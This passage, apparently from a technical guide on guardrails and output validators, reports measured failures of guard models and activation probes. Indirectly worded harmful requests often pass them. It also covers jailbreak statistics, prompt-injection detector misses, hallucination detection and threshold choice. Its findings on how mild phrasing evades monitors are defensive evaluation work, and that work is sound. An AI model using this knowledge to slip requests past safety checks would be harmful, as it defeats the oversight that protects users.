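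Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four were guard models that read the text. The other three read the protected model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a request. Two of these were probes, small classifiers trained on the activations. The third, Latent Guard, compared the activations with those for known harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chats. The table gives results for the most indirect wording.

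| Monitor | AUROC | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

The four text guards caught between 4% and 55% of the harmful requests that Gemma did not refuse by itself, and all seven monitors did better on the ones it did refuse. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is less certain because its scores clustered so close to the maximum that rounding noise decided some verdicts. Karne therefore used the majority verdict from three runs.

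The AUROC column shows little of the problem. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC summarises performance over every possible threshold, but an operator has to use one, usually one that flags few ordinary chats. If every harmful request scores above 92% of ordinary chats and below the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only the top 1% of ordinary chats catches none of the harmful requests. Karne's AUROC also pools all 647 requests, so high scores on those that Gemma refused offset low scores on those it answered.

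The shared weakness seems to come from treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. As the wording softened, the internal signals of harm fell in both Gemma and the guards Karne examined. Karne also shifted Qwen3Guard's activations on indirect requests by the average difference between indirect and blunt versions. With the text unchanged, the share of answered requests that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%.

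*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) also compared Latent Guard with models' own refusals at equal false-alarm rates. Latent Guard caught fewer harmful requests than refusals did in 13 models when it read the activations at the end of the user's request, as Karne's version did. It caught more in 12 models when it read them just before the reply, so an activation monitor can improve on refusals if it reads the activations at the right point.

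Karne's requests were all in English and single-turn. Two human checkers agreed that the indirect version was the least explicit in more than 80% of the sets they saw, but they often couldn't tell the middle wording from the blunt one. The findings for the indirect wording are therefore the most reliable. Most of the gap also appeared with a second protected model, Qwen3-32B, though with that model gpt-oss-safeguard caught answered and refused requests about equally often when the wording was indirect.

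### Pairs of monitors, and retraining

Flagging every request that either of two monitors flags should help if the monitors miss different requests. Karne tried all 21 pairs of monitors on the 344 requests that Gemma had refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when the wording was softened. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, let 153 of them through. Adding WildGuard reduced this to 108, but the pair also flagged 1.8% of ordinary chats. When gpt-oss-safeguard alone was allowed to flag the same share of ordinary chats, it let 116 through.

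When Karne held the pairs to a total of 1%, none of them beat gpt-oss-safeguard by this method. Averaging two monitors' rankings did better for one of the 21 pairs, which let through 133 harmful answers. All seven monitors together let through 184, more than the best one alone, because each had to use a stricter threshold to stay within the limit. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent, so multiplying their miss rates would usually underestimate how many requests a pair will miss.

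Retraining worked much better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest, which included 105 indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Each retrained version used a new threshold, set so that the model flagged 1% of ordinary chats.

| Training examples | Answered requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged | Average recall on 24 other tests |
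|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus safe requests that resemble harmful ones | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings, with two further corrections | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

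After training on harmful requests in all three wordings, the guard caught nearly all harmful requests, but it also learned to associate indirect wording with harm. It flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests, up from under 1%. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data removed almost all of that side effect. The guard still flagged 9% of harmless requests containing words that usually go with harm, compared with 0.4% before any retraining.

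To reduce those false alarms, Karne added 1,350 safe requests that look harmful, taken from an existing collection, to the guard's training data. The false alarms barely fell, and the gains on other tests disappeared. Many of the added requests were indirectly phrased, so the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as safe. When the harmful requests in the training data appeared only in their original wording, the guard caught only 4% of answered requests, far fewer than the untrained guard caught.

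For the last row of the table, the training also included harmless requests that contain alarming words, again in three wordings, and a penalty for changing the original guard's verdicts on harmless text. This halved the false alarms on such requests, but the guard then caught fewer harmful requests that used persuasive framing. A developer who retrains a guard to fix one kind of miss needs to rerun the whole test, including the parts the guard used to pass.

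### Tests on answers

All of Karne's monitors check requests, not answers, so the figures of 4% to 55% are not miss rates for output validators. An answer to a softly worded request may spell out the harmful content in full, which could make it easier to recognise than the request. Testing a validator on the application's own drafts also accounts for refusals automatically, because a refusal contains nothing for the validator to catch.

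Reading the answer has not made the task easier for guards so far. On TRACE, the 18 guards averaged an F1 of 75.8% on prompts and 70.5% on final answers. One reason may be that some guards hardly use the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed harmless. A guard handled a pair correctly if it flagged the harmful answer and passed the harmless one.

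The first version of HaloGuard flagged the harmful answer alone in just 13.9% of the pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged the harmless one alone, as a guard that responded to the answers but often misjudged them sometimes would. It seems to have relied on the prompt, which was the same for both answers. When it flagged a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

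The guard probably learned this shortcut from its training data. About 98% of the harmful answers in that data were harmful from the first word, so the guard could do well without tracking how an answer developed. An output validator that uses the same shortcut would probably share the weakness that Karne measured, since it would pass whatever followed a mild-looking prompt.

Lenin and colleagues trained a second version on 106,043 more answers, with a harmless counterpart for each harmful one, and averaged it with the first. F1 over six public test sets rose from 72.8% to 83.6%. Some of that gain may be specific to those tests, because the team had studied the guard's errors on them when deciding what new answers to generate.

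The team also found that this kind of test can easily mislead. In an early attempt, the harmful and harmless answers in the training pairs came from different models. The retrained guard handled 88% of the test pairs correctly, but its average score on the six public tests hardly changed. The team thinks the guard had partly learned to tell the two models apart. A developer who builds such pairs should generate both answers with the same model.

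The closest counterpart to Karne's indirect requests is *BabelSafe*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), a benchmark of rules drawn from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 jurisdictions. The team disguised violating requests as routine professional inquiries and collected Qwen3-8B's answers, which break the rules without sounding malicious.

| Guard | Caught, plain requests | Caught, disguised requests | Caught, answers | Safe answers flagged |
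|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 94% | 72% | 44% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 44% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46% | 47% | 45% | 45% |

Both gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard did worst on answers, missing more than half of the unsafe ones. Llama Guard 3 1B appears to have caught as many as gpt-oss-safeguard, but it flagged safe answers just as often as unsafe ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart. Qwen3Guard's 3% result is surprising because the same model scored an F1 of 83.6% on the answers in TRACE. It did worse than gpt-oss-safeguard partly because it applied its own fixed categories, which may not cover everything the regulations forbid, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each answer.

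Five models labelled the examples in BabelSafe, and Zhao and colleagues kept only those on which at least four models agreed. Human annotators agreed with those labels 81.6% of the time on average, so some of the apparent misses may be labelling errors. Unlike Karne, Zhao and colleagues did not vary how openly an answer was phrased while keeping its harmful content the same. Their results suggest that mild phrasing hides harm in answers too, but they do not show how much of the difficulty it accounts for.

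### What 508 failed attempts prove

During two pilots in which users asked about 26,500 questions, the Government Digital Service recorded 508 attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat. It reported that its safeguards prevented all of them. Zero successes doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 508 fail is

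(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁸.

The chance of seeing no successes in 508 attempts falls to 5% when the success rate *p* is 0.59%. Any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so statisticians call 0.59% the 95% upper bound. After *n* attempts without a success, this bound is about 3/*n*, and 3/508 also gives 0.59%. At that rate, 10,000 further attempts would produce about 59 successes, so the clean record is compatible with a system that fails fairly regularly once enough people try.

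Both assumptions behind the bound are doubtful. Attempts are not independent if one person tries ten variations of the same trick. If the 508 attempts included only 50 different ones, the bound would be about 6%. The attempts are representative only if later users behave like the pilot users and the system stays the same, but the assistant has since opened to the public. People who deliberately try to evade a check also adapt to it, so the check may do worse against later attempts than it did against earlier ones.

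The count includes only recognised attempts, so one that succeeded unnoticed would be missing from both the number of attempts and the number of successes. The count also covers the whole system. An attempt can fail because the input check rejects the question, the model declines, or the output validator stops the draft, and the total of 508 doesn't separate these causes. The output validator could have stopped none of them. To measure its share, GDS would need to record which part stopped each attempt and run the validator on drafts that the earlier checks would normally prevent. The team had acknowledged in *GOV.UK Chat understanding and addressing jailbreaking in our generative AI experiment* (2024) that it could not completely prevent deliberate misuse.

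The same arithmetic applies when a test finds no false alarms. In three of its six categories, *SITO* found none among 115 to 118 harmless English texts. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.2%, by a slightly more cautious calculation than the shortcut. If it were that high and 1% of texts were harmful, only one flag in five would be correct.

### Looking for misses in live traffic

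A prepared test shows how the validator handles violations that the developer thought to include. Finding the others means reading answers that passed in ordinary use. The validator in the earlier example of a million answers passed 989,110 of them, including 100 that broke the rule, or about one in 10,000. Reading *n* of them at random turns up at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

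which reaches 95% at about 30,000 answers. At one answer a minute, that is 500 hours of reading.

Those hours would yield only a rough estimate. The readers should expect to find three violations, which scales up to about 99 misses among all the passed answers. The validator blocked 900 violations, which reviewers can count by checking the blocked answers, so the estimated recall would be 90%. But a sample with three violations is consistent with anything from about 20 to 289 misses in total, so the true recall could be anywhere from 76% to 98%. Reading 100,000 answers and finding ten violations would narrow this range to between about 83% and 95%.

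A language model can read the 30,000 answers first. If it wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones, people would have to check about 300 answers. Nearly all of these would be false alarms, so counting them as violations the guardrail missed would overstate the number of misses a hundredfold. People also need to read a sample of the answers the model cleared, because the estimate would otherwise leave out violations the model overlooked.

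Reviewers can save more time by choosing which answers to read. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes sorting passed content into groups by a classifier's score. People label a random sample from each group, and the estimate weights each group by its size. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people decide what counts as a violation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also uses a risk score only to choose what to sample, not to label it.

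Suppose a second model gives a risk score to each of the 989,110 passed answers, and the riskiest 1% contain 80 of the 100 misses. Reading 3,000 answers from that group should turn up about 24 violations, enough for a fair estimate of the 80. Reading 3,000 from the remaining 979,000 will almost certainly turn up none. By the rule of three, finding none can't exclude a rate of one in 1,000 in the larger group, or about 980 further misses. Sorting by risk score therefore reduces the reading needed to count the violations that the second model detects. Violations that neither model detects still take as much reading to find as before, and Karne's results on pairs of monitors suggest there may be more of them than independent errors would produce.

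## Checking whether an answer is true

An answer can follow every rule about advice, tone and personal data and still be false, and the operator may have to pay for the error. In November 2022, after a grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

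In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that customers need not check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

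Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. A validator could have caught the mistake by comparing the reply with the linked page.

### Supported, true and complete

Comparing an answer with its source documents tests groundedness, which is whether the documents support what the answer states. A grounded answer can still be false or leave out something the user needs.

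Suppose a council's assistant answers questions about a winter heating grant. It retrieves last winter's page: "The grant is £200. You can apply if you receive Pension Credit. Apply online by 31 March." This winter the council cut the grant to £150 and changed nothing else. The table shows three possible answers.

| Answer | Supported by the retrieved page | True | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The grant is £200. If you receive Pension Credit, apply online by 31 March." | Yes | No | Yes |
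| "The council pays a heating grant. Apply online by 31 March." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The grant is £150. If you receive Pension Credit, apply online by 31 March." | No | Yes | Yes |

A groundedness check passes the answer with the outdated amount and the answer that leaves out Pension Credit, but flags the only answer that is both true and complete.

An answer can be supported by the retrieved page and still be wrong if that page is old or is the wrong one. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), a test of legal assistants, counts an answer as grounded if the retrieved passages support it, even if those passages are irrelevant to the question, so it scores correctness separately.

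### A groundedness check step by step

A typical check on the £200 answer has four steps:

1. **Split the answer into claims.** A language model rewrites it as short statements that make sense on their own: the grant is £200, applicants must receive Pension Credit, people apply online, and the deadline is 31 March.
2. **Find the relevant passage.** For each claim, the software searches the source documents for the text most likely to settle it.
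3. **Judge support.** A model compares each claim with its passage and decides whether the passage supports it, contradicts it or does not mention it.
4. **Combine the verdicts.** The software usually applies the strictest one, so a single contradicted or unmentioned claim fails the whole answer.

All four claims match last winter's page, so the answer passes.

Each step can introduce mistakes. Splitting "If you receive Pension Credit, apply online" can produce "People can apply online", which drops the condition. A search that returns the wrong paragraph makes a supported claim look unsupported. The judge can give a wrong verdict even when the search returns the right paragraph, and combining the verdicts then turns that one error into a failed answer.

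Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define the difference between support and truth formally. Let *R* be the reference text and *c* a claim in the answer. The answer fails the test of support if, for at least one claim,

*R* ⊭ *c*,

meaning that *R* does not provide enough evidence for *c*. It fails the test of factual correctness if, for at least one claim,

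*R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or *c* is a specific factual claim and is false.

The symbols *R* ⊨ ¬*c* mean that the reference contradicts the claim. This definition of correctness assumes that the reference is right. If the reference were last winter's page, the true statement that the grant is £150 would fail both tests.

Both tests check only the claims an answer makes, so neither can detect a missing claim. A completeness check has to start from the question and the sources, list what the user needs to know, and look for each item in the answer. Trying to prove the answer correct under a formal policy can also expose a missing condition, if someone has encoded it as a rule.

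### GOV.UK Chat's 90%

The Government Digital Service evaluates GOV.UK Chat's answers separately for groundedness, factual accuracy and factual completeness. Ranking current guidance higher makes outdated answers less likely. If GOV.UK does not contain a complete answer, the assistant can give a partial one and acknowledge the gap.

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Inaccurate answers often cover only part of the user's question. Many of them may therefore contain no false statement, and a groundedness check would pass them.

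The remaining 10% describes the assistant's answers, not the output validator's error rate in telling good answers from bad.

The accuracy figure also leaves out questions that get no answer. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If both figures apply to the same questions, about 79 in every 100 get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

### The arithmetic of ten claims

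As with the rules of a long policy, small error rates per claim become large ones per answer. Suppose every answer makes ten claims, each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The share of answers with at least one error is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Now suppose a groundedness check wrongly flags 3% of correct claims. The share of fully correct answers that it flags is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

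If the check also catches 90% of wrong claims, then out of 1,000 answers it flags about 170 of the 183 that contain an error and 215 of the 817 that don't, so more than half of the flagged answers are entirely correct.

Real errors and false alarms tend to cluster, so the same number of them affects fewer answers than this.

An application can limit the damage by deleting only the flagged claim, but this can create a new error. If the check wrongly flags the Pension Credit condition in the heating grant answer, deleting it leaves people who don't qualify with instructions to apply.

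### How well detectors perform

Researchers usually call these checks hallucination detectors. Some use "hallucination" for a statement that the source does not support, and others for one that is false. Detectors' test results also depend heavily on whether the errors in the test occurred naturally.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called TRIVIA+ from 3,224 answers that three models wrote from supplied texts. Human annotators labelled each sentence, and about 35% of the answers contained something that the text contradicted or did not mention. A detector trained on labelled examples had an F1 score of 66% on TRIVIA+. The same method scored 99.6% on an older dataset in which a model had planted the errors on request. A vendor's result on planted errors may therefore be a poor predictor of how its detector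 will perform in use.

A prompted judge, the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 82% of the unfaithful answers in TRIVIA+, and 60% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the faithful answers. Its F1 fell from 71% on source texts under 1,000 characters to 62% on those over 5,000. Individual human annotators were only about 77% accurate even after training, so each answer received several labels.

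Newer models did better in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), though the task was different. Selvam and Ghosh altered one fact in the source passages for each question, had three models answer from the altered passages, and then had the same models judge the answers against the originals. For example, one original passage reported a 48% rise in basketball attendance, and the altered version reported 35%. An answer of 35% was faithful to the altered passage but false according to the original, and a judge that had seen only the altered passage would have had no reason to flag it.

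GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 78% to 91% of the answers that repeated the altered fact, depending on which model judged and which wrote the answer. Measured precision ranged from 78% to 94%. True precision is probably higher, because the test counted a flag as a false alarm whenever the answer didn't repeat the altered fact, even if it contained another mistake. People who reviewed 25 apparent false alarms found no genuine ones, only other real errors, labelling mistakes and unclear cases. These 25 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to calculate a corrected precision.

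The same experiment tested whether models judge their own answers more leniently. The model that wrote an answer was 0.5 percentage points less likely than the other judges to catch the altered fact in it, and the margin of error included zero. Using one model for both writing and checking may therefore add little risk from leniency, at least when the judge has the correct source. Low leniency does not help when both calls receive the same outdated page.

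### Rare errors in real text

Both experiments contained many more errors than most applications produce. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with a lower error rate, in which detectors checked real peer reviews against the papers under review. Annotators found misstatements in 20 of 1,161 reviews, or 1.7%. In one published example, a reviewer asked why the authors had chosen a threshold of 0.5, when the paper had used 0.2.

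| Detector | Reviews with errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 is the only one of these that an editor could use without sorting through hundreds of false alarms. Its recall is uncertain, because it caught 17 of the 20 errors, which is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. The results also depend on whether the annotators found every error, since a flag on one they missed would count as a false alarm.

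Giving the judge single sentences made the task easier. On the part of the benchmark with planted errors, GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of the reviews that contained an error, but its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 73% of the clean reviews. On single sentences, it caught 73% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 16% of the correct sentences. Even at this lower rate, false alarms would add up over a long answer. If the judge flagged each correct sentence independently at that rate, it would flag at least one sentence in 83% of texts made up of ten correct sentences. Checking sentence by sentence still shows a reviewer where the suspected error is.

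### Detectors that answer a different question

A detector can be accurate at a different task from the one its operator intended. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations. Lynx caught nearly all of them, but only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct, because it also flagged incomplete answers and refusals. The team had rejected GPT-OSS-120B for making the same mistake.

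GPT-5 then reread every answer that Lynx flagged and sorted the problem into a category such as contradiction, unsupported addition, omission or refusal. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. This second check removes false alarms but does not find errors that Lynx missed.

Prompt wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions as factually correct or not. They then gave several judges the same answers with short reference answers, using one prompt about whether the reference supported the answer and another about whether the answer was factually correct. The table adds up the results for two of the judges.

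| Judge | Prompt | Correct answers flagged | False answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Does the reference support it? | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Is it factually correct? | 15% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Does the reference support it? | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Is it factually correct? | 11% | 14% |

With the prompt about support, GPT-5.4 flagged most correct answers, typically because they included true details missing from the short reference. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have applied the same prompt less strictly. A builder can't assume that two strong models will apply the same standard for "supported".

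GPT-5.4's strict reading is a fault only if the goal is to find false answers. GOV.UK Chat's model is instructed to answer only from GOV.UK guidance, so a true detail from its training would break that instruction. The developer has to decide whether such details are acceptable, put that decision in the prompt, and test the judge's verdicts against those of people who applied the same standard.

### Checking without a supplied source

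When an application has no source documents, or its sources may be wrong, the checker can look for evidence itself. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI agents that verify legal citations by searching for court opinions and reading them. GPT-5 found more than 80% of the misquotations and misrepresented rulings, while weaker models found about half. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per case. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or lacked page information, so even a careful agent could not always check a quotation.

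Another approach compares repeated answers. The software puts the same question to the model several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. One measure is semantic entropy, which extends the entropy formula for two verdicts to any number of groups. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, it is

−Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

It is 0 when all the answers agree. The method assumes that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it invents.

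That assumption fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. The entropy is then 0, the same as if every answer were correct. The council's assistant would have this problem if it always retrieved last winter's page, because every answer would give the grant as £200.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect on science and trivia questions. They drew 15 extra answers to each question and called an error consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well different methods ranked wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones. Across four models, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. It can score below chance because right answers sometimes vary, which makes them rank as more suspicious than consistent errors.

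Using a larger model may not solve this. In the Qwen and Llama families that Tan and colleagues tested, the larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. These models date from 2024, so the pattern may differ in newer ones.

A developer with access to the model's internal states can train a probe to detect false answers, much like the probes for harmful requests. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on consistent ones. They scored lower when trained on science questions and tested on trivia, or the reverse, which is closer to what happens when users raise new subjects.

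Adding a probe on a second model raised the scores on consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. The second model helps because models often have different misconceptions. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A second model is less likely to help with the heating grant if it relies on the same outdated page.

### Whether detection is possible in principle

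*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether any algorithm could detect hallucinations with unlimited computing power and time. It assumes a list of possible worlds, *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on, where each world is the set of statements true in it. One of them, *K*, is the actual world, but the detector does not know which. The set *G* contains every statement the language model can produce, and the model hallucinates if *G* contains anything outside *K*.

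At each step, the detector receives one more true statement, and every true statement appears eventually. The detector can check whether a statement belongs to any of the listed worlds and whether the language model can produce it. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its guesses are correct.

The main theorem is that such a detector exists if and only if some algorithm could identify the actual world from true statements alone. Learning theorists have known since 1980 exactly when this is possible, and few collections of worlds meet the condition.

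For example, suppose an assistant says every ticket number is valid. Either that is true, or only the numbers from 1 up to some limit are valid. The detector is shown valid numbers in order, starting from 1. If there is no limit, it must eventually settle on "no hallucination". Suppose it gives that answer after being shown 1 to 500. The limit could still be 500, in which case the assistant hallucinates, so if the detector is now shown only repeats of those numbers, it must eventually change its answer. The numbers can then resume at 501 until it changes back. Repeating this makes the detector change its answer forever, even though every number appears and the assistant never hallucinates.

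Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which each world contains the multiples of one number, and mistakenly state that no detector exists for it. A detector can identify the world from the smallest number it has seen, because the smallest multiple of a number is the number itself. The error does not affect the theorem.

Detecting hallucination becomes possible if the detector eventually receives every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector can guess "no hallucination" until it finds a statement labelled false that the language model is able to produce. It will eventually find one if the model hallucinates, and otherwise its guess remains correct. In the ticket example, the label "501 is invalid" is enough to decide. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for every countable collection of worlds.

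An output validator has to decide whether a particular answer is false, but the theorems are about whether a model can ever produce a false statement. They also put no limit on how many examples the detector needs, and they assume every label is correct. The impossibility result therefore does not set a minimum error rate for a groundedness check, and the positive result does not show that a few thousand labels are enough to train a good detector.

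It is useful to collect labelled false answers as well as good ones, from the application's own traffic where possible. When Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on labelled examples with planted errors, its F1 on single sentences with such errors rose from 70% to 91%. But on the real reviews, the trained version caught only one more error than the untrained one and still raised 252 false alarms.

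## Choosing how strict the validator should be

Many validators return a score, and the developer must choose the threshold above which to block an answer. Lowering it catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable answers. Where to set it depends on how much harm a missed violation does compared with a blocked acceptable answer.

### The threshold rule

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of violating the rule. If the validator passes it, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. If the validator blocks it, the expected cost is 1 − *p* times the cost of a false block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

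(1 − *p*) C_block < *p* C_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

If a false block costs as much as a miss, the validator should block any answer that is more than 50% likely to be wrong. Suppose a pharmacy chain's assistant answers questions about children's medicines. A false block sends the parent to a pharmacist on the phone, which costs the chain £4, and the chain estimates that a wrong dose costs £800 on average. A miss then costs 200 times as much as a false block, so the validator should block any answer with more than a 4/804 (about 0.5%) chance of being wrong, even one that is 99% likely to be right.

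A validator can therefore be worth running even when most of its blocks are mistakes. In the earlier example of a million answers, the validator made 9,990 false blocks and 900 correct ones, or about 11 false blocks for each correct one. If a miss does more than about 11 times as much harm as a false block, that validator is better than none. If a miss does 200 times as much harm, the validator cuts the total harm from the equivalent of 200,000 false blocks to about 30,000.

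Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, uses the same reasoning to choose between models. With *b* for the base rate, *f* for the false-block rate, *m* for the miss rate and *λ* for the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false block, the average cost per item is

(1 − *b*)*f* + *bλm*.

Hu gave the models about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public safety tests. The table applies the formula to three of the models and to two policies that need no model.

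| | False blocks | Misses | Cost at *b* = 5%, *λ* = 1 | Cost at *b* = 5%, *λ* = 10 | Cost at *b* = 50%, *λ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.12 | 0.36 | 2.75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Pass everything | 0% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Block everything | 100% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

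Each model is the best of the three in one of the columns, as Hu found. But the middle column is the only one where any of them beats both passing everything and blocking everything, the two policies that need no model. When harmful items are rare and a miss counts no more than a false block, passing everything is better. When half the items are harmful and misses count heavily, blocking everything is very slightly better than using Gemma. These models made many more false blocks than an operator would normally accept, but any validator is worth comparing with these two policies.

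### Scores that behave like probabilities

The threshold rule needs a probability, and a validator's score may not be one. If the scores are calibrated, then, for example, about 5% of the answers that score 5% violate the rule being checked. Developers can check calibration by grouping labelled answers by score and counting the violations in each group.

Even a calibrated score holds only for the mix of answers on which the developer calibrated it. Let *s* be a score calibrated on a test set in which half the answers violate the rule. If the violations and the acceptable answers in real traffic resemble those in the test, and only their proportions differ, then

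*p*/(1 − *p*) = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *b*/(1 − *b*).

At a base rate of 0.1%, a score of 90% means a probability of 0.9%. The pharmacy's probability threshold of 0.5% corresponds to a score of 83%. A developer who blocked every output scoring above 0.5% would block far too many.

Many models are also overconfident. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison gave scores that were too close to 0% or 100%. The usual correction is temperature scaling (unrelated to the temperature setting that controls randomness). It divides the log-odds of a score *s*, log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), by a constant fitted to labelled examples. The best constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At 9.0, a score of 99% falls to 62%. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

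Temperature scaling cannot change the order of the scores, so a violation that scored lower than most acceptable answers will still score lower after scaling. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text planted in an input to redirect a model, in *From Detection to Decision*. Their detectors check inputs, but output validators have the same problem. At a threshold of 50%, Llama Prompt Guard 2 missed 39,119 of 41,981 attacks and gave the missed attacks an average score of 1.1%. Scaling raised that average to 28.7%, but the detector still missed all 39,119.

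An accurate guard can still give unreliable confidence scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards it tested but that their confidence was less reliable. Guards that reason before answering can have even less reliable scores, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the guard writes it. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. When Na limited false alarms to 1% of harmless items, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, because there were almost no scores between the two extremes at which to set a threshold.

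Very low thresholds are also hard to verify. If the true violation rate is 0.5%, a developer should expect five violations in 1,000 answers, but finding five is compatible with any rate from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The pharmacy could label 1,000 borderline answers and still not know whether to block them.

GOV.UK Chat's output check returns no score, so it has no threshold to adjust. Developers can change how strict such a validator is by rewording the rules, telling the model what to do when in doubt, or running it several times and choosing how many votes are enough to block an output.

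### What the errors cost

The pharmacy's £4 is the price of a phone call, but its £800 is mostly a judgement about how bad it is to injure a child, and two reasonable people could differ on that figure by a factor of ten. If it were £8,000, the threshold would fall to 0.05%, and if it were £80, the threshold would rise to 4.8%. Some misses do have a known monetary cost, as when Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812, but that figure leaves out everyone who received a similar answer and never sued.

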